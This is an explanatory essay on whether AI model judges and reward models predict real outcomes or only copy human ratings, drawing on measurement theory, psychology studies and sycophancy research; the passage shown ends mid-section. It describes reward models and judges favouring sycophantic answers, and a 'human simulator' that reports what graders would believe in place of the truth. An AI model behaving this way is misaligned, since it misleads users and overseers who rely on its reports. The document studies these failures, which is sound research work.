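# Can model judges predict real outcomes, or only human opinions?

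## What does a model judge measure, and what counts as an outcome?

A model judge is an AI model that scores or compares the outputs of AI systems. Developers turned to model judges because most of what a modern system writes, such as an explanation, a summary or a software plan, has no answer key, and having people mark it is slow and expensive. The use of judges has since spread well beyond marking. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes developers using them to compare systems, label data and supply scores for training new models.

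In each of these jobs the judge stands in for a person, and researchers check it by how often its verdicts match people's. But someone who asks an AI system for help usually wants a result beyond the response itself. A programmer wants the work finished, a student wants to pass the algebra exam, and a patient wants to get better. A judge may reproduce human opinion of the help very well, but researchers need separate evidence to show whether its scores predict any of those results.

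### How the two kinds of judge work

The more common kind is the prompted judge, a large language model (the sort of system behind ChatGPT) that follows written instructions. The developer gives it the task, the output and a rubric (a list of criteria, sometimes with points attached), and it returns a score or a verdict, often with reasons. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of the method. Its judges either compared two answers and picked one (or declared a tie), or graded a single answer. In some cases they were also given a reference solution. The number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of systems. Grading single answers takes fewer judgments, but the grades are likely to shift when the developer swaps one judge model for another.

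A reference solution can help a judge even on problems it can solve itself. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, pairs of answers to ten maths questions, and it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. It could solve some of these problems when asked separately, but seeing the wrong answer had led it to make mistakes in its own working. Failures fell to 6 when the instructions told it to solve the problem first, and to 3 when the researchers put its own independent solution into the prompt. GPT-4 is long obsolete, so 14 in 20 is not a reliable estimate of the current failure rate.

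A reward model, the other kind, gets no rubric. Its developers collect pairs of outputs for the same prompt, record which one a person preferred, and train a model to attach a single number to any output so that preferred outputs get higher numbers. The usual recipe comes from a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, and which *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes as the default for this job. For a prompt $x$ and two outputs $y_1$ and $y_2$ with scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, the probability that a person prefers the first is

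$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of one point gives about 73%, and a gap of two gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible, by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over all pairs, where $y_w$ is the output the person chose and $y_l$ is the one they rejected. The loss is large when the model scores the rejected output well above the chosen one.

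The formula fits only the probability that a rater picks one output over another. It uses only the gap between two scores on the same prompt. Adding five points to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the predictions, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading the raw score as an absolute utility. The score has no unit, so a score of 3 doesn't mean, for example, three minutes saved.

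The model also assumes that one scale covers everything people care about and that it doesn't matter who the rater is. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that real preferences often break these assumptions. If half the raters want a short answer and half want a thorough one, the best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores is zero, just as it would be if nobody could tell the answers apart.

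(The two kinds are less separate than they look. Part of Zheng and colleagues' case for prompted judges was that chat models had often already gone through training on human preferences, and so leaned towards human taste before anyone wrote a rubric.)

### Agreement with people as the standard

Researchers normally validate a judge by having several people rate each item in a test set, merging the ratings into one "gold label" per item, usually by majority vote, and counting how often the judge gives the same label. Zheng and colleagues set this pattern. They had six models answer 80 questions and collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with these raters 85% of the time on the first turn of the conversations, while the raters agreed with each other 81% of the time. Counting ties, the figures were 66% and 63%. Their headline result,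 over 80% agreement on general chat, became the standard justification for using model judges. But agreement depended heavily on how much the two models being compared differed in quality, ranging from 70% for pairs of similar quality to nearly 100% for pairs with a large gap.

Newer work still evaluates model judges by their agreement with humans. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of software specification design, two human reviewers agreed on 89.6% of rubric criteria, and a single model verdict agreed with a reviewer on 89.9%. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) likewise supports using a model judge to score a benchmark on the grounds that the judge agrees with humans about as much as humans agree with each other. This is a good argument for replacing a human rater with a cheaper one, but it doesn't establish whether the human rater was measuring the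 right thing.

It is often unclear what a model judge measures. Chehbouni and colleagues reviewed how researchers used SummEval, a set of human-rated summaries often used to validate judges. The original annotators rated five summaries side by side, on a scale from 1 to 5. Later studies had judges rate them one at a time or in pairs, on scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, and one study confused fluency of writing with disfluency, a speech disorder. Even a high correlation between the human and model ratings is therefore hard to interpret.

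*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a considerably stricter test of whether a model can replace human annotators. At least three people label about 50 to 100 items. The researcher then leaves one person out and checks, for each item, whether the model or that person comes closer to the others' labels. Let $\rho^f$ be the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and $\rho^h$ the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. The model beats that person if $\rho^f$ is significantly larger than $\rho^h-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the model being cheaper (0.1 against crowd-workers, 0.2 against experts). The researcher repeats this for every annotator and may replace them with the model if it beats at least half of them.

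This is a stricter standard than raw agreement. On a sample from MT-Bench, the question set that produced the 85% figure, none of the six models Calderon and colleagues tried passed with a plain prompt. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to data where different people label different items. They found that judges passed in 71 of 201 pairings of judge and dataset, or in 95 with the best prompt for each.

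But Calderon and colleagues prove that the perfect judge always returns the annotators' majority vote or, for numerical scores, their average. A judge that spotted a bug every annotator had missed would lose that item. Omar and colleagues report one reassuring check against truth, using photographs with known labels. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. However, people label those photographs correctly 94% of the time, so human consensus rarely differs from the truth there. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that every test built on human labels has the same limitation when raters and model share a bias.

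The second procedure deals with items that have more than one defensible rating. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) note that a rater who must answer yes or no to "is this toxic?" may find both answers reasonable and pick one. People and models break such ties differently, so the agreement figure partly measures tie-breaking. Guerdan and colleagues instead have raters mark every option they find reasonable, and compare the judge with those responses. The final version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial models. In it, the usual forced-choice method selected judges that performed as much as 31% worse than those the new method selected. Performance is still measured against human judgment, in this case the range of readings that careful raters would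 endorse, without the effects of inattention and forced choices.

### From opinion to outcome, by way of one coding request

Suppose a programmer asks an AI assistant to fix an invoice export that times out for large customers. An evaluator could take a measurement at at least five points.

The user's rating comes first. The programmer clicks thumbs-up before running anything, because the reply is clear and the code looks plausible. A senior engineer then grades the reply with a rubric and gives it a low mark, because the code loads every invoice into memory at once, which the user never noticed. The engineer's mark is better informed but still an opinion, because the engineer has read the code without running it, just as a prompted judge would.

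Then somebody runs the export. It finishes and produces the expected file, because the data for this firm's largest customer fits comfortably in memory. Verified correctness now contradicts the expert's judgment. It can mislead too, since a test covers only what its author thought of, and perhaps nobody thought of refunded invoices.

In practice, a model's reasoning can be rated highly even when its answer is wrong. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared models' predictions of European Court of Human Rights rulings with the actual rulings, and found that the rated quality of the reasoning was essentially unrelated to whether the prediction was right. The study was small, and a court ruling is a less clear-cut standard than a software test.

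The fourth measurement is what the programmer does with the code. A programmer may reject correct code because it relies on a library the firm doesn't allow, or put flawed code straight into the product because they are in a hurry. Behaviour is hard to classify because it is a fact about the world, recorded after the output arrived, but it mostly reflects what the user thought of the output at the time.

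The measured result comes last. It could be how long it took to get a working export to customers, or how many faults turned up over the following month. Even if the code is correct and the programmer keeps it, the job can take longer than it would have by hand, because checking unfamiliar code takes time. A clumsy, badly rated answer, on the other hand, may save time by containing the one hint the programmer needed. Timing the job isn't enough to tell whether the assistant helped, because nobody saw how long the same job would have taken without it. That requires a comparison, ideally a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the help.

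Researchers often call results like these "downstream", but the word can also refer to a model's performance after training on a judge's scores. For example, a developer might train a chatbot to earn higher scores from a reward model, then test the chatbot on a benchmark. An improvement shows that training with the reward model helped on that benchmark, but not that users finish their tasks sooner. Guerdan and colleagues also use "downstream" for tasks such as filtering toxic content, where success means making the same allow-or-block decisions as human raters would.

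### Criterion validity

In measurement theory, criterion validity is the degree to which a score is associated with the outcome it is meant to stand for. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) divides it into a concurrent form, where the score and the criterion are measured at the same time, and a predictive form, which for AI means predicting performance in real use. Agreement with human raters is instead evidence of what Chehbouni and colleagues call convergent validity, where one measure lines up with another measure of the same thing. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), a set of guidelines for using judges, observes that developers typically finish by correlating the judge with a chosen reference, and that this covers only one aspect of validity.

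A model judge can be consistent and still miss changes in meaning. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven judges with small edits to texts. The judges scored 0.945 on keeping their verdict when an edit preserved the meaning, but only 0.319 on changing it when the meaning changed.

Criterion validity describes how well a score predicts a particular outcome, so a judge can have it for one outcome and lack it for another. A model that judges code might predict the hours spent but not the faults found a month later. To estimate criterion validity, researchers need cases with both a score and a measured outcome. Such cases are scarce because outcomes are hard to measure, which is also why model judges are popular.

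How much can agreement tell in the meantime? Less than one might hope, and simple algebra gives the limits. Write $J$ for the judge's score, $H$ for the human rating and $Y$ for the outcome. If $a$ is the correlation between $J$ and $H$, and $b$ the correlation between $H$ and $Y$, then the correlation between $J$ and $Y$ must lie in the range

$$ab \pm \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}.$$

If a judge correlates 0.8 with human ratings, and those ratings correlate 0.5 with time saved, the judge's own correlation with time saved can be anything from about −0.12 to 0.92. The judge might be useless for predicting time saved, or much better at it than the human raters it was built to copy.

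## Can a copy of human ratings predict outcomes better than the ratings themselves?

A copy of human ratings can predict outcomes better than the ratings themselves, and psychologists explained why decades before anyone used a language model as a judge. People are inconsistent, so a clinician who reads the same patient file twice, a month apart, may well reach two different verdicts because of boredom, poor sleep or the file they read just before. These influences are unrelated to the patient, so they can only weaken the link between the verdicts and what later happens to the patient.

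A statistical model fitted to a few hundred of those verdicts estimates which facts usually sway the clinician, and by how much. It can't capture the effect of bad nights, because nothing in the files corresponds to them. The model therefore keeps the clinician's policy (the rule the clinician uses, consciously or not, to turn facts into verdicts) and removes most of the rater noise. Psychologists call this judgmental bootstrapping. It matters for AI evaluation because it requires no measured outcomes.

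### Twenty-nine clinicians and their models

The method came out of an older argument about whether experts predict better than formulas. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies that had compared them, and the formulas generally predicted better. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, found no study in which clinicians had beaten a formula when both used the same coded information. But fitting such a formula requires data on past outcomes. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, wanted a method for people who don't have that data, such as a suicide-prevention worker who only occasionally learns what became of a caller.

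To test the idea, Goldberg needed a task with known answers. He used data on 861 psychiatric patients whom hospitals and clinics had diagnosed as either psychotic or neurotic. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated each patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic, seeing only the patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear regression that predicted the psychologist's ratings from the 11 scores, without using the diagnoses. He then checked how well the ratings and the regression's predictions each correlated with the diagnoses.

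The typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's correlated 0.31. Of the 29 models, 25 were more accurate than the psychologist they were modeled on. When Goldberg fitted the models on only a tenth of the patients and compared them with the psychologists on the rest, 72% of the models were still more accurate. These gains are small. A diagnosis is also a professional opinion, though a better informed one, so predicting it is a weaker test than predicting whether patients recovered.

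Goldberg also averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists. The average correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, better than the typical model. Fitting a model to the average didn't improve it (0.33), because averaging had already removed most of the noise. A model judge trained on single ratings may therefore improve on those ratings more than it would on the average of a large panel.

Later reviews mostly support Goldberg. Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, found 11 comparisons of experts with models of them. The models were more accurate in eight, less accurate in one and tied in two. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, pooled 259 judgment tasks from five decades of research and found an average correlation with the truth of 0.55 for people and 0.64 for models of them. They calculated the second figure from published statistics, without testing the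 models on new cases, so it is probably slightly too high.

Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, excluded studies that had coached the raters with feedback and found that copies outperformed the raters by an average of 0.07 over 52 tasks. The gain was 0.12 for novices but only 0.03 for experts, with a margin of error that easily includes zero. This makes sense if experts are more consistent to begin with, and it suggests that a copy of casual users' thumbs-up clicks would improve on the originals more than a copy of careful specialists' ratings would.

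Results in Dawes's article cast doubt on the idea that the copies succeed by capturing the raters' expertise. He compared models of the raters with models whose weights he and a colleague drew at random, keeping only the right sign (so that, say, higher past grades always counted in a student's favour). When graduate students at Illinois predicted other students' first-year grades, their predictions correlated 0.33 with the real grades, while the models of them correlated 0.50 and the random models averaged 0.51. Giving every predictor equal weight yielded 0.60, and equal weights beat the models of the raters in all five of the datasets he reports.

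So the raters' sense of how much each factor matters contributed little. They knew which factors to look at and which direction was good, and most of the rest of the gain came from combining the factors the same way every time. A judge trained on thousands of ratings should therefore have to beat a simple checklist that gives each factor equal points.

### The lens model equation

Whether a copy beats its rater depends on a few quantities, which Tucker set out in 1964 in what psychologists call the lens model equation. The name comes from the picture of a person viewing the world through a set of cues, such as questionnaire scores or the length and tone of an answer. Run two regressions on the same cues, one to predict the outcome and one to predict the ratings. Then

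$$r = G\,R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}.$$

- $r$ is the correlation between the ratings and the outcome, which is the rater's criterion validity.
- $R_e$ is how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the outcome. It is low when luck matters a lot, or when the cues leave out something important.
- $R_s$ is how well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the ratings. Someone who applied a linear rule without ever wavering would have an $R_s$ of 1.
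- $G$ is the correlation between the two weighted sums, so it measures how closely the rater's policy matches the best one.
- $C$ is the correlation between the leftovers, meaning the part of the outcome and the part of the ratings that the two sums fail to predict. It is above zero when the rater is on to something that the regressions miss.

A model of the rater applies the rater's weights with perfect consistency and has no leftover, so its correlation with the outcome is simply $G R_e$. The model wins whenever

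$$G R_e(1-R_s) > C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2},$$

that is, whenever the rater loses more through inconsistency than they gain from whatever the model leaves out.

Goldberg's psychologists averaged $G=0.68$, $R_e=0.46$, $R_s=0.77$ and $C=0.08$. Inconsistency lowered their correlation with outcomes by about 0.07, and the part of their judgment that the model missed raised it by a bit under 0.05, so the model's net gain was roughly 0.03.

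The much larger loss came from $G$. With the best weights, the 11 scores would have correlated 0.46 with the diagnoses, against 0.31 for the typical model. Pooling all 29 psychologists raised $G$ only from 0.68 to 0.72. If each psychologist had misjudged the scores differently, pooling should have cancelled most of the error. Most of it remained, so the psychologists must have shared much of it, and copying or averaging their judgments would not have removed that shared error.

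### Substance and polish

The same thing is easier to see in an invented example. Suppose people rate an AI system's answers, and four independent quantities, each with variance 1, are in play. Substance $T$ is how sound the answer is, and polish $P$ is how well it reads. Luck $U$ covers everything else that affects the user's result, and $E$ is rater noise. Let

$$\text{outcome} = 0.8T + 0.6U, \qquad \text{rating} = 0.5T + 0.5P + 0.71E.$$

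Polish does not affect the outcome, but raters reward it as much as substance. The rating and the outcome each have a variance of about 1 and share only substance, so the correlation between them is the product of their weights on substance, $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.40$.

A judge that copies the rating policy perfectly scores each answer as $0.5T+0.5P$, without the noise. Its covariance with the outcome is still 0.40, but the standard deviation of its scores is only 0.71, so the correlation rises to $0.40/0.71 = 0.57$. A judge that scored substance alone would reach 0.80, the highest correlation possible for a judge that can't predict luck.

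| Who or what scores the answer | Correlation with one person's rating | Correlation with the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Average of five people | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Perfect copy of the rating policy | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Judge of substance alone | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The step from 0.40 to 0.57 comes entirely from removing noise. The gap between 0.57 and 0.80 is shared bias, which the copy has learned as faithfully as everything else. (In the terms of the lens equation, $R_e=0.8$, $R_s$ and $G$ are both 0.71, and $C$ is zero.)

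The middle column shows a problem with the current practice of choosing the judge that agrees most with people. A developer who did this would pick the copy and reject the far better judge, which agrees with a rater no more than a second rater would.

Real raters can be much worse than these invented ones. Armstrong describes a 1917 study in which experts rated 500 ears of corn to predict the harvest. The experts agreed substantially with one another, and a model of a typical expert closely matched their ratings, but the model correlated only weakly with the actual yield. The experts gave too much weight to the length of the ear. Love and Wentz (1917) concluded in *Correlations between ear characters and yield in corn* that a judge at a corn show could not pick out high-yielding seed by looking at it. Measured by agreement, the experts Armstrong describes were excellent raters, and a copy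 of them would have passed most of the tests that developers now give to model judges.

Raters sometimes record useful details but lose that information when they form an overall verdict. Dawes describes a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom later died. Doctors coded features of each patient's biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings had essentially no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a regression fitted to survival times did predict survival from the coded features. In Kaufmann and Wittmann's figures for the same task, a model of the doctors' overall ratings did no better than the doctors (a difference of −0.01), as one would expect, since applying the doctors' rating policy more consistently doesn't help if the policy doesn't predict survival.

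### When the raters know something the copy can't see

So far, the part of the ratings that the copy doesn't reproduce has been nearly pure noise, but it could also contain useful information. Meehl's standard example was a broken leg. A formula may predict a person's habits very well and still fail on the day the person breaks a leg, which any bystander would notice. Armstrong applies the example to a racehorse, but adds that no researcher had found the problem serious in practice.

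Users of AI systems often have this kind of knowledge. A programmer who rates a piece of code may already have run it, or may know that their company forbids a library it uses. When an answer that looks correct gets a bad rating, a judge that is given only the conversation can do no better than treat the rating as noise.

In the substance-and-polish example, suppose the $0.71E$ in the ratings partly reflects $U$ because the rater has seen some of the outcome. Let $C$ be the correlation between $E$ and $U$. The copy's correlation with the outcome is 0.57 whatever the value of $C$. The rater's correlation matches that when $C$ is about 0.39, rises to 0.61 when $C$ is 0.5, and would reach 0.82 if $E$ were all knowledge of the outcome and no noise.

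The average $C$ in Karelaia and Hogarth's collection is only 0.05, far below 0.39. In most of those studies, though, the experimenters gave the rater and the model the same list of cues, so the rater had little private knowledge. $C$ averaged 0.13 where raters had to find the cues themselves and 0.03 where the experimenters supplied them, and the models' advantage was smaller where raters found their own cues. Rating one's own working session is much closer to finding the cues oneself.

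People sometimes predict outcomes better than models that copy their ratings. Kaufmann and Wittmann list a study in which clinicians and students estimated IQ from inkblot tests and did better than models of themselves by 0.14 to 0.19. In a much larger study of the Israeli army, 116 interviewers rated 26,197 conscripts on their chances of success. The interviewers' ratings correlated 0.230 with later disciplinary trouble, compared with 0.216 for the models.

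Armstrong explains the army result by saying that the interviewers gave credit for independence, which has no obvious connection with discipline, and that the models applied this mistaken rule every time. This can't fully explain the result, because a wrong weight lowers $G$, which reduces the accuracy of both the rater and the model. As long as the policy predicts better than chance, the rater can beat the model under the equation only if $C$ is above zero. The interviewers must therefore have been using something valid that the models' linear sums of six scores did not contain.

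Unlike those regressions, a modern judge can learn the part of $C$ that comes from raters combining visible facts in ways a weighted sum can't express. For example, raters may prefer a long answer to one question and a short answer to another. The rest of $C$ comes from facts that aren't in the judge's input, and a larger model doesn't help with those. The developer has to add the test results or the firm's rules to the input.

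### Can a strong judge outgrow its raters' policy?

A perfect copy gets no higher than 0.57 in the invented example. But a large language model, unlike a regression trained from scratch, may already have learned a fair amount about what makes code correct or an explanation sound. Training on the ratings would then only have to get the model to use what it has already learned.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with a small model in the role of the fallible human. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label fresh examples, mistakes included, and trained a much stronger model on those labels. For comparison they also trained the strong model on correct answers, to see the best it could do. Their measure was the share of the gap that the strong model recovered:

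$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{strong model on weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model on correct answers} - \text{weak model}}.$$

If the weak model gets 60% right, the strong model trained on its labels 75%, and the strong model trained on correct answers 90%, then training on the weak labels recovered half the gap. A strong model that simply copied the weak model, including its errors, would recover none of it. On a set of 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, and nearly 80% with an extra training term that rewarded confident predictions. This is a stronger result than Goldberg's because the weak model's mistakes came from lack of ability and so fell on particular kinds of example, which makes them more like shared bias than random slips.

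Burns and colleagues describe the recovery as particularly poor for training a reward model, the task that matters most here. The "correct answers" for that task were also human preferences. Full recovery would therefore have shown that a strong model can learn what people like from a small model's flawed labels, but not that it can learn what helps people from their flawed ratings.

The models in that experiment are several generations old. Theorists have since tried to establish when the effect should occur. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the strong model's error that depend mainly on the quality of the weak teacher and on the training objective. One practical consequence is that developers should stop training before the strong model starts to fit the teacher's mistakes. This risk is greater for a large network than for Goldberg's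 regressions, which had only 11 weights for 861 cases and could hardly memorise individual errors. For numerical predictions, the paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, the strong model's error is lower than the teacher's by at least the amount the two disagree.

The substance-and-polish example helps show what such a guarantee is worth. The simplest version uses squared error, and the target here is $0.8T$, the predictable part of the outcome. The ratings miss it by 0.84 on average. A student model that can represent both substance and polish settles on $0.5T+0.5P$, which differs from the ratings by 0.50 and misses the target by 0.34. A student that could represent only substance would settle on $0.5T$, which differs from the ratings by 0.75 and misses the target by only 0.09. In both cases, the student's improvement over the ratings equals its disagreement with them, as guaranteed.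 But the substance-only student does so well because it cannot learn the raters' mistake, whereas all large language models can detect polish.

Paul Christiano and colleagues raised a similar worry in 2021 in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report on how to get a model to reveal what it knows. Suppose people train a model to answer questions, and grade its answers by their own best understanding. At least two strategies would earn good grades. The model could report what is true, as far as it can tell, or it could work out what a person would believe on seeing the same evidence and report that. Christiano and colleagues call a model that does the second a human simulator.

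Simulating the graders and answering honestly give the same answers wherever the graders are right, so the grades differ only where the graders are wrong. In those cases simulating them scores higher, because the honest answer is marked as a mistake. More data of the same kind makes this worse, and so does a more capable model, since it will be better at predicting people. In the invented example, the copy leaves half of the variance in the ratings unexplained, while a judge of substance leaves three quarters. Training on ratings will therefore push the model towards copying them, even if it could distinguish substance from polish perfectly.

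Burns and colleagues concede that their experiment may understate the danger. Their strong models had probably never learned much about how small language models go wrong, so imitating the teacher's errors was hard. Future models are likely to represent very well how people think and where they go wrong.

This argument is about what training rewards, so it doesn't prove that judges trained on ratings become human simulators. A model might instead learn to judge what is true if that were easier, especially from a small number of fairly accurate ratings. Prompted judges are also somewhat protected, because a developer can tell them to check the work. But a judge can have the relevant knowledge and fail to use it, as GPT-4 did in the maths test by Zheng and colleagues.

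To find out which strategy a judge has learned, researchers need cases where people are predictably wrong and somebody knows the right answer. More human ratings won't show this, because the simulator would match them better.

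## Which human misjudgements do model judges repeat?

Three kinds of error can lead a judge to give a bad answer a good score. An inherited error is one the judge learned from its raters, so most people would make it too. A judge's own error is one that a competent person reading the same material would avoid, such as overlooking a faulty step in a proof. A missing-evidence error happens when nothing in the judge's input shows that the work failed.

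Better ratings can remove the errors a model judge learns from human raters, but they do little about its other errors. A more capable model may make fewer errors of its own. If the judge errs because it lacks evidence, the fix is to show it the test results or the database.

### What raters miss

People notice fewer mistakes in confident text. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told models to answer either cautiously or assertively, and had crowd-workers who didn't know about that instruction mark the factual errors. The researchers also carefully marked 300 examples themselves to estimate the true error rate. The crowd-workers missed errors in all kinds of answers, but missed more in assertive ones. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious answers, which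 were shorter and so made fewer claims.

Assertiveness correlated 0.68 with ratings of overall quality. Part of that correlation may be legitimate, since better answers may also sound more assured. But the annotators had trouble judging each quality separately. When Hosking and colleagues showed an answer under the wrong question, annotators marked it as less factual, though its facts had not changed. The researchers suspect that people form a general impression first and then mark errors to match.

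Human raters also tend to reward sycophantic answers, which tell users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, then used the labels to predict which response people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But the effect was modest. No single feature changed the probability of a preference by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also rewarded truthfulness.

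Sharma and colleagues' feature didn't distinguish agreeing with a user who is right, which isn't a mistake, from agreeing with one who is wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated the two by having a model grade whether each user's claim deserved agreement. The more agreeable response was preferred more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in the dataset Sharma and colleagues had used, 8.6 in votes from the public site Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries. Much of this gap came from claims that deserved agreement.

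For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. A judge could therefore learn plenty of sycophancy from Chatbot Arena but almost none from Community Alignment. How sycophantic human raters are depends a lot on who they are and what they think their job is.

People can also be wrong about what drives their own choices, which matters for prompted judges because their rubrics often start from what people say they care about. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026), 50 people read descriptions of 16 work emails and made 750 comparisons, each time choosing which of two emails they would rather have an AI draft. Their choices correlated 0.60 with the effort of writing the email and about zero with its urgency, yet they ranked urgency as their top reason.

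The average ranks were close (2.06 for urgency and 2.18 for effort, out of four), so calling this a complete inversion, as Lai and colleagues do, is a bit strong. But a rule that weighted the features by people's stated priorities predicted 57.7% of choices, compared with 58.9% for equal weights and 61.3% for weights taken from their behaviour. Asking people what mattered was slightly worse than not asking. (The emails were hypothetical, so the study can't show whether help with the effortful ones would have saved more time.)

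In *Human-AI Collaboration* (Mayer, Song and colleagues, 2025), participants played a game in which they and an AI teammate intercepted moving targets, aiming for a high team score. They tried two teammates and picked the one they preferred. One teammate ignored its partner's plans. It earned the most points itself, and when targets were scarce, its teams also had the highest combined score, by a small margin. People chose it in only 20% of the comparisons that included it when targets were scarce, and in 23% when targets were plentiful.

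Neither the person's own score nor the AI's did much to predict which teammate people chose. People preferred teammates whose scores were close to their own and, when targets were scarce, teammates that didn't steal targets they were already chasing. It is reasonable to want a teammate who leaves you something to do, but a developer who trains a judge on such choices and reports its scores as performance is mistaking that preference for a measure of how well the team played.

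### The same errors in judges

The most direct evidence that model judges inherit human misjudgements comes from a test that Sharma and colleagues gave to both people and a reward model. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote three answers to each: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive, sycophantic answer that agreed with the mistaken user. The reward model, which Anthropic had used in training Claude 2, scored the sycophantic answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Crowd-workers also became less reliable at choosing the explained correction as the misconceptions got harder.

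This was a stress test, because the researchers had selected each sycophantic answer as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. They also ranked the misconceptions' difficulty by how plausible Claude 2 found them. Some of the reward model's failures on the hard ones may therefore have come from ignorance it shared with Claude 2, a related model, rather than from human misjudgements.

Style is harder to classify as a repeated human misjudgement. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked judges for an overall preference and separate preferences on five criteria. Averaged over four judges, the overall score correlated 0.999 with style, 0.88 with correctness and 0.11 with conciseness across the models they compared. A judge that forms one overall impression and then scores the criteria to match would produce numbers like these, much as Hosking's annotators seem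 to have done.

Their editing experiment is more informative. They changed every response from the top-scoring system in one specific way and measured how far the system's score fell.

| Change to the responses | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Blander, more repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

A false fact lowered the judge's rating about a fifth as much as brevity did. Without human ratings of the same edited responses, it is unclear whether the judge inherited those priorities from people. People might mark down the sarcastic versions just as much but the short ones far less.

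Feuer and colleagues also compared rankings of eight leading models. Two benchmarks with known answers, HELM and LiveBench, correlated 0.94 with each other. Human votes on Chatbot Arena correlated 0.68 with HELM and 0.65 with LiveBench, while the judge-based benchmark Arena-Hard correlated only 0.40 and 0.51. The judge's rankings therefore matched tested ability less closely than the human votes it was meant to imitate, even though they correlated 0.81 with those votes. Eight models is very few, but the direction makes sense because Chatbot Arena's rankings already average over many voters, so a judge has little rater noise left to remove and can still add errors of its own.

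Newer judges differ in how they treat length. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 judges compare 50,013 pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and detail. Verbosity was associated with the preferred response in one of their reference datasets and with the rejected response in another. A judge's preference for long answers could therefore be an inherited error by one standard and sound judgement by another, and only outcome data can show which it is.

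Confident wording affects model judges as well as people. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, a 2024 test of five judges, found that words of confidence or doubt shifted the verdicts of all five, though the more capable ones shifted less. In one comparison the shift made a small Llama model 7.1% more accurate, so the effect doesn't look like a simple copy of people's trust in assertive text.

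A judge's instructions can also lead it to reward sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues turned values such as supportiveness and social harmony into rubrics and trained a small model to score well on them. After 1,000 training steps, the model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than one trained with rubrics that played down the same values. The researchers chose these values because they seemed likely to increase inappropriate agreement, and randomly chosen values increased it in some cases and reduced it in others. But when the problem comes from the rubric, collecting better human ratings wouldn't fix it.

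### Errors of the judge's own

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether judges can recognise a correct answer without relying on style. The researchers gave GPT-4o hard questions in maths, coding, reasoning and general knowledge, and kept those it answered correctly on some attempts and wrongly on others. This produced 350 pairs, each with one right and one wrong response. The same model wrote both, so their style was similar. Judges saw each pair in both orders and got no credit for a pair if their choice changed with the order.

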